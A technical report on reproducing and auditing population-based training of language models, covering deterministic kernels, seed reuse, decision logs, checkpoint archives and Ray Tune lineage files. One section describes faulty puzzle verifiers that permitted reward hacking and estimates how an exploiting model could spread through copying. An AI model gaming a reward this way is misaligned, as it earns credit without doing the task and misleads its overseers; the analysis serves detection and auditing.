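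Later systems have reduced this overhead. Xin and colleagues' method took between 1.04 and 1.17 times as long per token as standard software when serving requests. *DeepSeek-V4* describes deterministic, batch-invariant kernels for pretraining, post-training and text generation, which its developers say add minimal overhead.

The exactness holds only under fixed conditions. In the tests reported in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), repeated runs matched when they used the same GPU model, software versions, number format and division of the model across GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) removes the need to divide the model the same way by using kernels that always add in the same tree-shaped order. A population spread over several kinds of GPU would still have trouble keeping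 the GPU model fixed, because a copied model may move to a different kind.

Speed also depends on tuning settings for the expected workload. Xin and colleagues found that settings tuned for one kind of traffic could take 4.17 times as long on another. This could be a problem for populations where mutations change the length of the models' responses.

### Imposing the logged decisions

A less demanding approach is to log each copying decision and enforce it during the replay. In the three-member example, the log would record that A read a score of 0.65 for B at 10:00:00, which checkpoint A copied, the mutation that followed, and the new random stream. The replay then makes the same copy at the same step, no matter when B's score arrives.

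Even at 1,000 bytes per decision, a log of 2,000 decisions takes up only two megabytes. Checkpoints take up most of the storage, and most of the work is making the training program accept decisions from a file.

Imposing the logged decisions does not make the weights identical, since rounding errors can still build up within each segment. In the replay, A may copy B even though B's score is now lower than A's. The replay should therefore recalculate the scores and report where they disagree with the log. A few reversals in close comparisons would be normal, but a large one could mean that the log is wrong or the replay has drifted too far from the original run.

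### When every generation gets the same noise

A replay should use the same seeds as the original run, but reusing one seed throughout a run can be harmful. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) studied language models that learn from their own text. In each of three generations, a model continued 4,200 prompts, a filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those.

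The inference software, vLLM, chooses each token by a kind of lottery. For every token in the vocabulary, it draws a random number x from an exponential distribution with mean 1. It then divides each token's probability by its draw and picks the token with the highest ratio. Averaged over the other tokens' draws, a token with probability p and draw x wins with probability

exp(−x(1 − p)/p).

Averaged over all values of its random draw x, a token is chosen with its probability p, so a single response is a fair sample. But a token with a probability of 20% and a draw of 0.05 is chosen 82% of the time. If the whole batch shares one seed, every request has the same draw for that token at the same position, and the token appears there in many of the responses. Fine-tuning on those responses makes the token more probable. If its probability rises to 40% and the next generation repeats the draw,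 it will be chosen 93% of the time.

Liu and Han compared four ways of setting the seeds. For StableLM-2-1.6B, at least 98% of four-word sequences were unique at the start in every condition.

| Seeds within a batch | Seeds in the next generation | Unique sequences after three generations |
|---|---|---|
| One shared seed | Same | 15.2% |
| One shared seed | New | 95.5% |
| One per request | Same | 99.8% |
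| One per request | New | 99.9% |

Variety fell rapidly only when the requests shared a seed and every generation reused it. The damage remained in the weights, so when the researchers gave each request its own seed after the third generation, the phrase that had filled every response still appeared in 46% of them. Even when the requests shared a new seed in each generation, a single phrase spread to 15% or 30% of the responses by the eighth generation in two of three longer experiments.

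The effect disappeared at a temperature of 0.7, which makes sampling less random. The models had one to four billion parameters, and most conditions had only one run. But the same seeding pattern occurs in an earlier published study of recursive training. In one batch of its released data, three quarters of the texts appeared 54 to 60 times each, close to the 64 copies that a single call to the software would produce.

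Liu and Han did not test selection between competing models, but a population of language models that generate their own training data could have the same problem if each restart after a copy resets the sampling seed. Rewards might weaken the effect by filtering out bad text, or strengthen it if a repeated phrase happens to score well.

Giving each request a different seed does not prevent replay. A program can compute each seed from the run's seed, the generation and the request's number, and anyone who knows the rule can compute the same seeds again.

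It is probably best to share evaluation seeds within a generation and change them between generations. Giving all members the same test situations makes the comparison fairer, because no member gets an easier set. But if the same situations return in every generation, selection may favour models that suit those particular cases.

### Reporting what the seed did not fix

In *Outcome-Mass Alignment*, Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about the limits of their seeds. They trained language-model agents with reinforcement learning, and an appendix section covers run count, lineage and randomness. Each of their original results comes from one lineage with seed 0, where a lineage is a single training run, including any segments resumed after a stop. They do not count resumed segments as independent repeats, and they state that they do not claim bitwise determinism for their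 distributed kernels or asynchronous environments.

They later repeated some of the experiments with two other seeds, and the results show why the number of lineages matters. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the baseline method succeeded on 65.6% of tasks in the original run and on 47.7% and 46.9% in the new ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the new runs also used a lower sampling temperature during evaluation. Although the scores varied, their own method beat the baseline with all three seeds.

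The appendix also notes that the archive kept the text of the agents' responses but not the original token IDs. For a later analysis, the team had to convert the text back into tokens and check that the counts matched. The same text can correspond to different token sequences, so an archive for exact replay should also keep the token IDs.

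## A language-model population in 2026: tracing the ancestry of the best checkpoint

Population-Based Post-Training (PBPT), Xu and colleagues' 2026 system for language models, keeps every scored checkpoint in shared storage for the whole run. A researcher can therefore trace the best checkpoint back through each copy, and the team published such traces for populations of 8 and 16. Reproducing the same models by running the population again would be much harder, because the speed of each machine affects which checkpoints the program compares, which answers it trains on and sometimes which model it overwrites.

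### Eight learners and no coordinator

The main experiments used eight learners, each on its own machine with four Nvidia B200 GPUs. A model attempted a task, a program called a verifier checked the result, and the model learned from the reward. The base models were Qwen3.5 models with four or nine billion parameters. Training changed only an adapter, a set of small matrices added to the frozen base model. Copying a model therefore meant copying its adapter and the matching optimiser state.

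Of the four benchmarks, Enigmata consists of logic puzzles, Nemotron mixes mathematics, science questions, programming and instruction following, and AppWorld and Gaia2 test agents that use simulated apps such as email and calendars. Each learner trained for 66 hours, or 90 on Gaia2. A 66-hour population had a budget of 2,112 GPU-hours.

The learners have no central coordinator and exchange checkpoints and scores through a shared filesystem, as in DeepMind's original design. PBPT's immediate predecessor is *DexPBT* (Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues, 2023), which trained simulated robot arms and hands this way so that a run could continue when a few learners disconnected.

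DexPBT compares checkpoints after equal numbers of simulated steps. Xu and colleagues compare them after equal running time, because a change of settings in language-model training can alter the time per step by orders of magnitude. This is fairer to settings that use the hardware well, but it makes the run harder to reproduce. A slow machine will have trained less than a fast one after 20 hours, even though it would eventually reach the same step with the same amount of training.

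### One decision, step by step

Suppose learner A finishes an evaluation on Enigmata when its job clock reads 20 hours, and its new score is 73%. The job clock counts time spent on training, evaluation and restarts, but not time when the job is suspended.

For each peer, A looks up the latest record with a clock reading of at most 20 hours. Even if learner B has already reached hour 24 and scored 79%, A uses B's record from hour 19.8, when it scored 78%. A also ignores any peer whose latest eligible record is more than two hours behind on both the job clock and the ordinary clock, because that peer has probably stalled.

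The program then checks that a decision is allowed. The comparison must include at least four records, counting A's own. A must have run for at least 30 minutes and reached its third training iteration. If its settings have changed before, at least 40 more minutes and usually two more iterations must have passed.

| Learner | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 78.0 | 77.5 | 77.0 | 76.5 | 76.0 | 75.5 | 75.0 | 73.0 |
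| Group | winner | winner | winner | – | – | – | loser | loser |

The winners are the top 30% and the losers the bottom 25%, both rounded up. Only a loser can change, and what happens to it depends on how far it trails the best score b. The two thresholds also use s, the standard deviation of the scores, which is about 1.5 points here:

mutation threshold = max(0.1s, 0.02b) = 1.56 points

replacement threshold = max(s, 0.05b) = 3.9 points

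H trails B by 3.0 points, so with these scores it would keep its weights and mutate its settings at its own turn. A trails B by 5.0 points, so it discards its weights and needs a donor.

The donor pool contains the three winners and up to ten older records that scored at least as well as the current best, again with a clock reading of at most 20 hours. Suppose two older records qualify: a checkpoint F saved at hour 16, with 78.6%, and one A saved at hour 14, with 78.2%. Each of the five candidates is equally likely to be chosen, and the draw picks F's old checkpoint. A copies that checkpoint's weights and optimiser state, even though F's current model is not among the winners.

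For each hyperparameter, A then keeps its own value or takes the donor's with equal probability. Finally, each hyperparameter has a 20% chance of mutating. A numeric value is multiplied or divided by a random factor between 1.1 and 1.5, and an on/off switch flips. A resumes training with its own clock and iteration counter. The clock still reads 20 hours, although the new weights come from a checkpoint at hour 16, so neither the clock nor the counter shows how much training a model's weights have had.

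### Two family trees

The weights in this example come only from F's checkpoint from hour 16. The settings come from both that checkpoint and the model that A has just discarded, which supplies about half of them. A population of this kind therefore has one family tree for its weights and another for each hyperparameter.

On Enigmata, 55 settings could mutate, and 35 of them were sampling weights that control how often each family of puzzles appears in training. At each copy in the best model's weight lineage, a setting came from the donor with probability one half, so the chance that its ancestry follows the model's weights through k copies is 1/2^k. In the eight-member run, each learner made about ten copies on average. Over ten copies the chance is about one in a thousand, so probably none of the 55 settings shares the whole ancestry of the model's weights.

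A lineage replay can still work as long as the log records the settings used in each segment. But those records won't show where a setting came from. If the best model trained with an unusual learning rate, that value may have originated in a line with no surviving weights.

The older checkpoints in the donor pool also change the weight tree. In DeepMind's design, a line of descent ended when its last member copied another model. Here, the line's saved checkpoints can still be copied, so an extinct line can return. A learner can also return to its own earlier state. The genealogy must therefore record the exact checkpoint behind each copy, because the donor's number alone could refer to any of more than a hundred states.

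Even without this complication, the tree might show little about quality. Even if all eight models were equally good, random copying alone would leave a single common ancestor after 49 copies on average, and this run had 82. The ancestor would also be less distinctive than in the 2017 experiments, because all eight learners start from the same base model and differ only in their random seeds and, for five of them, a first round of mutations.

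Xu and colleagues traced the history of the Enigmata checkpoint with the highest validation score. They plotted update size against the precision of the gradient estimates, and the lineage moved back and forth between quite different settings. Across the population, the learning rate rose early and then fell, while the number of attempts per puzzle tended to increase later on. In the 16-member run, accuracy rose as the models' outputs became less random, with a rank correlation of −0.71 between accuracy and randomness. The team did not restart training from points on the lineage to test which changes mattered.

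### Noise and the two thresholds

The validation set for Enigmata has 229 puzzles, and the model attempts each one twice. At a success rate of 78%, the standard error of a score is at most √(0.78 × 0.22/458), or about 1.9 percentage points, so the standard error of the difference between two scores is at most about 2.7 points. The mutation threshold of about 1.6 points is well below that standard error, and the replacement threshold of 3.9 points is only about 1.4 times as large as it.

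The real error is probably smaller, because a model solves some puzzles every time and others never. If it always solved 60% of them, never solved 4% and had a 50% chance of solving each of the others, the standard error of a score would be 1.4 points.

However, the rule compares each loser with the best of eight scores, which is often high by luck. If all eight models were equally good and the errors were roughly normal, the lowest score would trail the highest by more than the replacement threshold over 80% of the time with an error of 1.9 points, and about half the time with an error of 1.4. In practice, copies were much rarer. Each learner had a new validation score about every 0.4 hours, so the population had roughly 1,320 scores in 66 hours, but only 82 copies. The waiting period after each change helps limit copying, as does the rule that a learner acts only on its own new score.

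Isaac Sim's *Population Based Training*, which documents a DexPBT-style system for a robot simulator, describes a rule that compares each model with the population's mean. One lucky score affects a mean less than it affects a maximum. But the example settings can put the cut-off only a tenth of a standard deviation below the mean, and nearly half of a normally distributed population would fall below that cut-off.

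Luck can also affect which checkpoints enter the donor pool. An old record qualifies if its score matches or beats the current best, and lucky scores accumulate as the run goes on. Once the models stop improving quickly, ten of the thirteen candidates could be older checkpoints with unusually good evaluations. Scoring a candidate again on fresh attempts before copying it would remove much of this bias, but would require one more evaluation per copy.

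### Obstacles to an exact replay

Reusing the seeds would leave most of the following sources of variation in place.

| Source of variation | What it can change | What the log needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | Donor, inherited settings, mutations, sampled answers | The results of the draws |
| Arrival of records | Which peers a learner compares itself with | The full comparison set |
| Machine speed and interruptions | How much training each compared checkpoint has had | Both clocks and all restarts |
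| Slow evaluation | Which checkpoints receive a score | The number of each scored checkpoint |
| Early end of answer collection | Which answers enter an update | The answers used |
| Time limits | Whether a slow attempt counts as a failure | The cause of each failure |
| Crashes and stalls | Whether the program forces a copy or mutation | The reason for each action |
| Changing evaluation settings | The score of a given set of weights | The settings behind each score |
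| Language-model judges on Gaia2 | Rewards and fitness | Each verdict |
| Rounding errors | Sampled answers and weights | Software and hardware versions |

Even when learners are matched by running time, the order in which their jobs start can change a decision. If one learner's job starts an hour late, that learner has no record beyond hour 19 when another reaches hour 20. It will later write a record that would have qualified, but too late for the comparison.

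Evaluation and training also compete for the same GPUs, so an evaluation slows down training. When evaluation falls behind, it skips to a newer checkpoint, so a good model may never receive a score. After a copy, the learner restarts its evaluation process and scores only later checkpoints.

The training data depend on timing too. In the initial Enigmata configuration, a learner starts 320 attempts per iteration, eight for each of 40 puzzles. It can stop collecting once 288 have finished, if enough of them are informative for training, and it then cancels the rest. Long answers take more time, so it probably cancels those most often. A busier GPU could change the set of answers and thus the update. On Gaia2, the program scores any attempt that takes more than 30 minutes as a failure, so a slow server can turn a success into a zero reward.

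The program forces a learner to copy a donor or mutate its settings, regardless of its fitness, if training or evaluation crashes or if no new score arrives for 2.5 hours (four hours on Gaia2). In a family tree, a copy forced by a crash looks the same as one that followed a low score. The published count of 82 covers every replacement and may include forced ones, so an auditor would need to know the reason for each one before treating it as evidence of selection.

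The evaluation temperature can mutate, which makes scores harder to interpret. It does not affect the training attempts. On Enigmata it could range from 0.05 to 0.75, so two learners with identical weights could have different expected scores. A learner that copies another's weights may immediately score differently from the donor, because it has an even chance of keeping its own temperature. On Gaia2 and AppWorld, the maximum message length could also mutate.

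Selection can therefore favour a learner for its evaluation settings. In an Enigmata run that began with poor hyperparameters, the temperature started at 0.1 and ended at a median of 0.057, close to the lower limit. Xu and colleagues also ran Nemotron again with the temperature fixed at 0.6. Average test accuracy was 58.6%, compared with 60.6% and 59.8% in two runs where the temperature could change and 49.3% for independent training. Most of the gain over independent training therefore did not come from changing the temperature. An auditor who re-scores a checkpoint still has to use its logged temperature, or a mismatch with the recorded fitness will mean little.

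### What the population achieved

The comparison group was eight independent runs with the same base model, starting settings and training time. The table gives test scores in percent, averaged over the last fifth of training. The "top" columns show the learner with the highest average validation score, which is the one a company would probably deploy.

| Benchmark | Independent, average | Population, average | Independent, top | Population, top |
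|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | 75.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Enigmata, poor initial settings | 40.9 | 76.4 | 45.9 | 76.7 |
| Nemotron | 49.3 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| AppWorld, normal tasks | 77.0 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld, harder tasks | 56.8 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 |

PBPT raised the population's average in every comparison, including Gaia2, but it did less for the top model. On Enigmata with well-tuned settings, the top PBPT model and the top independent model scored almost the same, and on the harder AppWorld tasks the top independent model did better. Part of the improvement in the average is expected from copying, since weak models do not stay in the population for long.

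The gain was largest when training began with poor settings. The independent runs improved at first, then deteriorated and did not recover. Copying without mutation prevented most of the damage and averaged 70.1%, and mutation added another six points. With well-tuned settings, mutation made no clear difference, and the version without it averaged 77.7%.

Xu and colleagues also ran Enigmata with 16 learners. The event counts cover each entire run, and the best scores are the highest single evaluations within 66 hours.

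| | 8 members | 16 members |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct configurations | 205 | 363 |
| Mutation events | 204 | 388 |
| Selection events | 82 | 180 |
| Best validation score | 80.35% | 82.10% |
| Best test score | 79.36% | 80.96% |

Doubling the population roughly doubled the number of events, so each learner copied and mutated about as often as before. The larger population also had twice as many chances of a lucky score. If all the models were equally good, the extra chances would raise the expected maximum by less than half a point on validation, so they probably don't explain the whole gain of 1.75 points, though there was only one run of each size.

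The team repeated the full run once with a new seed, on Nemotron. The average test score was 59.8%, against 60.6% in the original, and the top model scored 60.1%, against 62.0%. This is encouraging, but two runs are too few to show much about how often the method fails. In a separate test with the nine-billion-parameter model on Nemotron, scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 points within the population, compared with 3.4 among independent runs, but the population's members are not independent repeats.

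### Transferring the final settings

The population might have done better simply because it found better hyperparameters. To test this, Xu and colleagues combined the final settings of the Nemotron population into a single configuration. They took the median of each numerical setting and the majority choice for each switch or category. They then trained eight new models from the base model with these settings, without copying or mutation.

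The new models beat the original independent runs on both validation and test tasks but did not match the population. The final settings were therefore better than the team's hand-tuned ones, but a better fixed configuration of this kind cannot explain all of the population's advantage.

This doesn't show that copying weights accounted for the rest. The transferred settings stayed constant, while the population's settings changed during training, and settings that suit the last few hours may be wrong for the first few. Taking the median of each setting separately can also produce a combination that no member ever used. The population could have gained from its schedule, from the copied weights or from both.

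Another experiment on Nemotron let each learner mutate its own settings when its score was low, but blocked all inheritance of weights, optimiser state and settings. It averaged 52.2%, about three points above the independent runs and eight below the full population, so mutation alone did not produce the full gain. Because the experiment blocked the inheritance of successful settings as well as weights, it cannot isolate the effect of the weights either. Replaying the best lineage's schedule with several seeds would test that effect more directly.

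### How an exploit could have spread

The verifier supplies the training reward and the fitness score, so an error in it can affect both gradient descent and selection. Before the main experiments, Xu and colleagues found verifier defects in 13 of Enigmata's 36 puzzle families. In two arithmetic games, the player must reach a target number with the four basic operations, but the verifier also accepted other operators. The team notes that this allowed reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the intended task.

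Other faults would also have distorted training. Two sign errors in the generator made 3,070 of 6,024 sliding-tile boards unsolvable, so a model could earn about half the points by always answering "no solution". The magic-square verifier rejected 48.8% of its own reference answers. The team repaired the verifiers, replaced the faulty boards and removed the crossword family, where most of the evaluation clues and answers also appeared in the training data.

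The population results come from the repaired benchmark, so they contain no evidence that one of these exploits spread, but a rough calculation shows how one could have. The 229 validation puzzles are divided into 35 families, an average of about 6.5 each. If a learner discovered the extra operators and went from solving half the puzzles in both arithmetic games to solving all of them, it would gain about 6.5 puzzles, or 2.8 percentage points. That exceeds the minimum gap for mutation, and with a little luck in the evaluation it would exceed the gap for replacement. Other learners could then copy the exploit along with the rest of the adapter.

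Mutation could have helped the exploit spread. If it raised one puzzle family's sampling weight from 1 to 20 while the other 34 stayed at 1, that family would make up 37% of the training puzzles instead of 3%. A learner with that sampling weight would have far more opportunities to find and practise the exploit. It could then pass on its model weights and, half the time, the higher sampling weight too.

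Holding out validation puzzles does not protect against this, because the same verifier marks them. Separate scores for each family would help more. If a donor beats the recipient mainly on two families out of 35, a person should read some of its answers. Saving the answers would also let an auditor re-mark them after someone repairs the verifier and check which copying decisions the fault might have changed.

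### The log and the checkpoint archive

Whether a team can store the whole history depends mostly on how much of the model it trains. The usual Adam optimiser keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, and training in 16-bit precision normally also needs a 32-bit copy of those weights. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *LLMTailor* that a resumable checkpoint therefore takes at least seven times as much space as the 16-bit model. Leaving out the running averages can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes.

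PBPT's adapter for the four-billion-parameter model has about 16 million parameters, calculated from the layer sizes that Qwen publishes. FriendliAI lists a rank-32 adapter for the same model with 42.5 million parameters, where the rank sets the width of the added matrices. PBPT used rank 8, which needs a quarter as many parameters per layer, but its adapter covered more kinds of layer. At 14 bytes per parameter, a resumable checkpoint takes about 0.22 GB, plus one shared copy of the base model. A checkpoint from full training would be much larger, because the 16-bit weights alone take 9.3 GB.

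The following estimates are for the eight-member Enigmata run, with 1,320 scored checkpoints and 82 copies.

| What to keep | Adapter training | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| One resumable checkpoint | 0.22 GB | 65 GB |
| One donor checkpoint per copy | 18 GB | 5.3 TB |
| All scored checkpoints | 0.3 TB | 86 TB |
| Decision log | 13 MB | 13 MB |

The log estimate allows 10 kB for each score, including scores that led to no change. That should be enough for the comparison set, the thresholds, the random draws and the settings before and after, since Qwen's configuration file for the model takes 3.2 kB. Even for adapters, the checkpoint archive is over 20,000 times as large as the log. Saving every validation answer as token IDs would take at most about 60 GB, assuming four bytes per token and that every answer reaches the 24,576-token limit.

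PBPT already keeps every scored state during the run, because any of them may become a donor. For adapter training, preserving the archive mainly means not deleting it afterwards. Each saved state contains the weights, the optimiser state and the hyperparameters, but a faithful restart would also need the random-number state and the data position. On benchmarks where the learner stores tasks to practise again, the restart would also need the list of those tasks, which can hold up to 20,000 on Nemotron.

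For full training, 86 TB per run is a stronger reason to save less. Sun and colleagues halved storage by saving alternate layers each time and combining two partial checkpoints when training has to restart. In their tests, the resumed models reached the same final loss as the originals. This works well for crash recovery but is less suitable for an audit archive. The combined checkpoint contains layers from two different times, so the model was never in that state, and an auditor could not use it to check the fitness score that led to a copy.

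## Logging and replay in practice: Google's training service and Ray Tune

A team that runs population-based training with existing software usually has only the records that the software saves by default. The Google service that Li and colleagues built in 2019 keeps a separate record of every training segment and can re-execute the segments behind a chosen model. Ray Tune, an open-source Python library for running many training jobs at once, logs each copy on one line and can replay only the hyperparameter schedule.

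### A record for each training segment

The Google service splits training into trials, which are short, uninterrupted training sessions. In the team's experiments with WaveNet, a network that generates speech, each trial lasted 1,000 steps. When a worker finishes a trial, it reports its scores and the location of its checkpoint to a central controller, which replies with the next trial. The training code only has to load a checkpoint and report a score, and it needs no information about the population.

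The table shows the main fields of a trial's record, with an invented example for trial 52.

| Field | Content | Trial 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | Settings for this trial | Learning rate 0.00024 |
| Warm-start checkpoint | Saved state from which training starts | Last checkpoint of trial 37 |
| Parent | Trial that produced this checkpoint | 37 |
| Initiator | Trial whose completion led to this one | 41 |

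A trial number identifies one segment of training, so an auditor can trace a lineage just by following the parent numbers.

The initiator and the parent can differ because each finished trial starts a tournament. When trial 41 finishes, the controller draws an opponent at random from recent trials, by default those of the last two generations. The trial with the better fitness becomes the parent. If trial 41 scored 0.62 and its opponent, trial 37, scored 0.66, the new trial starts from the weights of trial 37. If trial 41 had won, it would have been both initiator and parent. The controller then mutates the parent's hyperparameters.

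If the record listed only the parent, trial 52 would look like an ordinary continuation of trial 37, with no link to trial 41. An auditor couldn't tell whether trial 41 lost a comparison, crashed or finished last, and wouldn't know which score trial 37 had to beat. The initiator field also helps auditors find missing records. Every finished trial starts exactly one tournament, so its number should appear once as an initiator unless the run stopped first.

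The record is still incomplete when the initiator wins, because both fields then contain the same number and none of the listed fields identifies the losing opponent. This would happen in half of all tournaments between equally good trials. Without the opponent's identity, an auditor can't check whether the win was narrow.

The comparison rule also matters because the service allows several fitness scores per trial. One rule requires a trial to be better on every score, while another compares the first score and uses the others only to break ties. If one trial scores 0.70 and 0.40 and another scores 0.68 and 0.60, the first is better under the tie-break rule, but neither is better under the stricter rule.

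A mutation can change the network's architecture. When it does, the service copies the variables whose names match, so the child inherits only part of its parent's weights. An auditor who compares the child's initial weights with the parent's final weights would find differences even though the record is correct.

The controller's decisions are easier to check because it stores no state between requests and computes each new trial from the list of existing ones. Anyone with the same list, code and random draws could therefore recompute a decision. The list must be the one the controller had at the time, since the final database also includes trials that finished later.

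### Re-executing a lineage

Li and colleagues call their version of lineage replay "training replay". The software starts from a final trial and traces its ancestors back to a trial with no parent. This gives a dependency graph, in which an arrow from trial 37 to trial 52 means that trial 52 starts from trial 37's checkpoint. The graph has no cycles, because a trial cannot start from a later trial's checkpoint. The software then sorts the trials so that each comes after its parent, and runs them in that order with their recorded hyperparameters.

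For a single model, the graph is a chain, and sorting just reverses it. Sorting is more useful when a team replays several models, for instance to combine their predictions. If two final models each have ten trials in their history and share the first six, the team needs to replay only 14 trials instead of 20.

The savings from replaying a single lineage grow with the population. In the WaveNet experiments, five workers trained for a total of 200,000 steps, or 200 trials. A population of five would complete about 40 generations in 200 trials, so replaying one lineage would run about a fifth of the trials. The service can also simulate a population of 20 with the same five workers. That population would complete about ten generations in 200 trials, and a replay would run about a twentieth of them.

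The larger population made slower progress for the same total compute, but its best model outperformed the smaller population's after the same number of training steps. Li and colleagues therefore recommend a small population if the team wants a single quick result and a large one if it expects to retrain the model later.

Li and colleagues' replay preserves the hyperparameters and the order of the trials. The trial record has no field for the random-number state or the position in the data, so the replayed weights will generally differ from the originals, and these differences carry over from each segment to the next. This matters little for the intended use, retraining on slightly different data, because the weights would change anyway. They do not report testing how closely a replay on the same data matches the original.

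An auditor could run a stricter test by starting each segment from its archived checkpoint, as in Nguyen and colleagues' spot checks, so that errors don't build up from one segment to the next.

The team also ran PBT and random search five times each and plotted the standard error of the mean objective at different levels of compute. PBT's standard error was consistently lower, which suggests that its results depend less on chance. Some of this difference is expected, because random search cannot correct a poor set of initial draws.

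However, five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. One method's standard deviation would have to be about 3.1 times the other's for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The lower spread at many levels of compute adds less evidence than it seems to, because every point on a curve comes from the same five runs. Models with similar losses can also behave differently.

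### Garbage collection

Large populations produce many checkpoints, so the service has an optional garbage collector. It periodically reads the records of all trials and deletes the checkpoints that the evaluator has already scored. A team can choose to keep the last checkpoint of each trial.

This works for training, where a checkpoint from the middle of a trial has no further use once it is scored. But an auditor can see the score and can't measure it again, because the model no longer exists.

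Keeping each trial's last checkpoint avoids most of the problem. After the first generation, each trial starts from another trial's last checkpoint, so both ends of nearly every segment would be saved. The 200 trials in the WaveNet example would leave 200 checkpoints, enough to re-run any later segment and repeat the evaluation used in any tournament. Re-running the first generation also requires its initial weights or the seeds that produced them.

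An auditor would need the checkpoints of losing trials to test whether the right model won, even after training no longer needs them. Under the default rule, that happens once a trial has started its own tournament and is more than two generations old, because it can no longer become a parent. If a team is short of storage, it would be better to delete checkpoints from the middle of trials first, after saving a hash (a short cryptographic fingerprint) of each one. The team can't restore a model from its hash, but can use it to confirm that a backup or an exact replay is the same model.

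### Ray Tune's log line

Ray Tune also calls its training jobs trials, but a Ray trial lasts for the whole run and keeps its name when another model's weights replace its own, so it is what this report has called a member. According to Ray's scheduler reference page, *PopulationBasedTraining*, members run asynchronously by default and become ready for comparison after every 60 seconds of training. A member in the bottom quarter copies one from the top quarter.

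Ray writes one line with six parts for each copy. The example comes from a log that a user posted on Ray's forum in *How to obtain the best schedule of hyperparameters from Population Based Training?* The run tuned several settings, but the table shows only eta.

| Content | Ray's name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Target trial tag | Member 28 |
| Donor | Clone trial tag | Member 19 |
| Recipient's iteration | Target trial iteration | 4 |
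| Donor's iteration | Clone trial iteration | 5 |
| Donor's settings | Old config | eta 3.24 |
| Recipient's new settings | New config | eta 3.89 |

The name "old config" is misleading because Ray's source code puts the donor's settings there. The line therefore omits the settings that the recipient has just discarded. An auditor has to find those in the recipient's previous line or, if it has none, in its initial configuration. The full name of member 28 is also confusing, because it still contains the initial eta of 14.59.

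The recipient's iteration number is one too low, because Ray updates a member's latest result only after the scheduler has acted. In the four lines the user posted, the recipients appear at iterations 4, 14, 24 and 24, although the results changed in steps of five iterations.

The donor's logged iteration can also be too high. Ray saves a strong member's checkpoint when that member reaches its own comparison. A weak member that copies it later receives this saved checkpoint, but the log gives the donor's latest iteration. This may explain why the replay in Ray's *A Guide to Population Based Training with Tune* changes the settings at iterations 32 and 39, even though the example saves and compares models every five iterations.

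The line contains no name or hash for the checkpoint, so readers can't tell from the log alone which model the recipient received. Ray's *PBT Function Example* warns that a member may resume from a stale checkpoint if the saving and comparison intervals don't match.

Ray prints both members' scores to the console during a copy but doesn't write them to the log file. If the chosen donor has no saved checkpoint, Ray skips the copy and reports this only on the console. Teams lose both records unless they save the console output.

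The scheduler also has no seed setting. It chooses the donor with Python's shared random generator, so other code in the same program can affect the choice. OPTIMA, a package documented on a CERN website, includes a modified scheduler with its own seeded generator. The modified scheduler uses this generator to choose the donor and for most mutations. But when a mutation replaces a setting with a new value from a continuous range, it draws that value without the seeded generator. By default, each setting has a 25% chance of such a redraw. The seed also doesn't control the timing of the members.

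### Following the weights through the policy files

Ray Tune records each copy as a line in a global file and keeps a policy file for each member. During a copy, it replaces the recipient's policy file with the donor's and then adds the new line. A policy file therefore records the history of the member's current weights, much as a lineage does.

The one exception is when the donor has never copied another member and so has no policy file. Ray then leaves the recipient's old lines in place and adds the new one below them, even though the old lines describe weights that the recipient no longer has.

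Kai_Yun, in *[Tune PBT] Population Based Training*, a thread on Ray's forum, asked how to interpret the files from a run with four members and nine copies. A Ray developer explained that member 0 had copied member 2, which had earlier copied member 1. Member 0 then copied member 3, which had no history, and the other three members then copied member 0. This would leave three lines in member 0's policy file and four in each of the others, which matches the 15 entries Kai_Yun counted. Those entries record only six distinct copies, so the other three of the nine would appear only in the global file.

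The user who posted the real log had a related problem. In the policy file for the best member, eta started at 3.24, but the same member's results file showed 36.87, then 1.00, 2.97 and finally 21.09. The source code suggests that both files could be right. The results file records the settings used in one slot, while the policy file traces the history of the weights and may contain old lines that no longer apply. As a check, the new settings in the last line of the policy file should match the member's final settings in the results file.

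The following four log lines are invented. They come from a population with members 0 to 3, and the best final model is in slot 0 at iteration 50.

| Line | Recipient | Donor | Recipient's iteration | Donor's iteration | Donor's learning rate | New learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 19 | 20 | 0.120 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 29 | 30 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
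| 4 | 0 | 2 | 39 | 40 | 0.012 | 0.0144 |

The lineage can be reconstructed by reading the lines from the bottom up. In line 4, member 0 copied member 2. The nearest earlier line with member 2 as the recipient is line 3, where it copied member 3. No earlier line has member 3 as the recipient, so the lineage starts with member 3's initial weights. The model trained in slot 3 until iteration 30 at a learning rate of 0.010, in slot 2 until iteration 40 at 0.012, and in slot 0 until iteration 50 at 0.0144.

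Member 2 replaced its weights twice, and the copy recorded in line 3 overwrote the one recorded in line 2. Someone who followed line 2 by mistake would trace member 2 back through member 1 to member 0's initial model and get a starting learning rate ten times too high.

Member 0's policy file would contain all four lines, because member 2 kept its old lines when it copied member 3, and member 0 then copied member 2's whole file. Ray's replay code removes the irrelevant lines as the reconstruction by hand does, by reading upwards and stopping when a line's recipient isn't the donor in the line below.

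The log has to be read in line order, not by iteration number. In the real log, member 2 is the recipient twice at iteration 24, because it first copied a model from iteration 20, trained back up to 24, and then copied another member. The lines have no timestamps, so sorting or merging the log files may make the order impossible to recover.

### What Ray's replay restores

Ray's *PopulationBasedTrainingReplay* describes a scheduler that takes one policy file and trains a single model. The model starts with the settings of the earliest ancestor in the file. At each logged change, Ray saves a checkpoint, changes the settings and resumes from that checkpoint. For the invented log, the model would start at 0.010, switch to 0.012 at iteration 30 and to 0.0144 at iteration 40.

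The scheduler restores the hyperparameters and the iterations at which they change, so this is a schedule replay. It does not restore the original initial weights, data order or random numbers, and it does not repeat the comparisons with other members.

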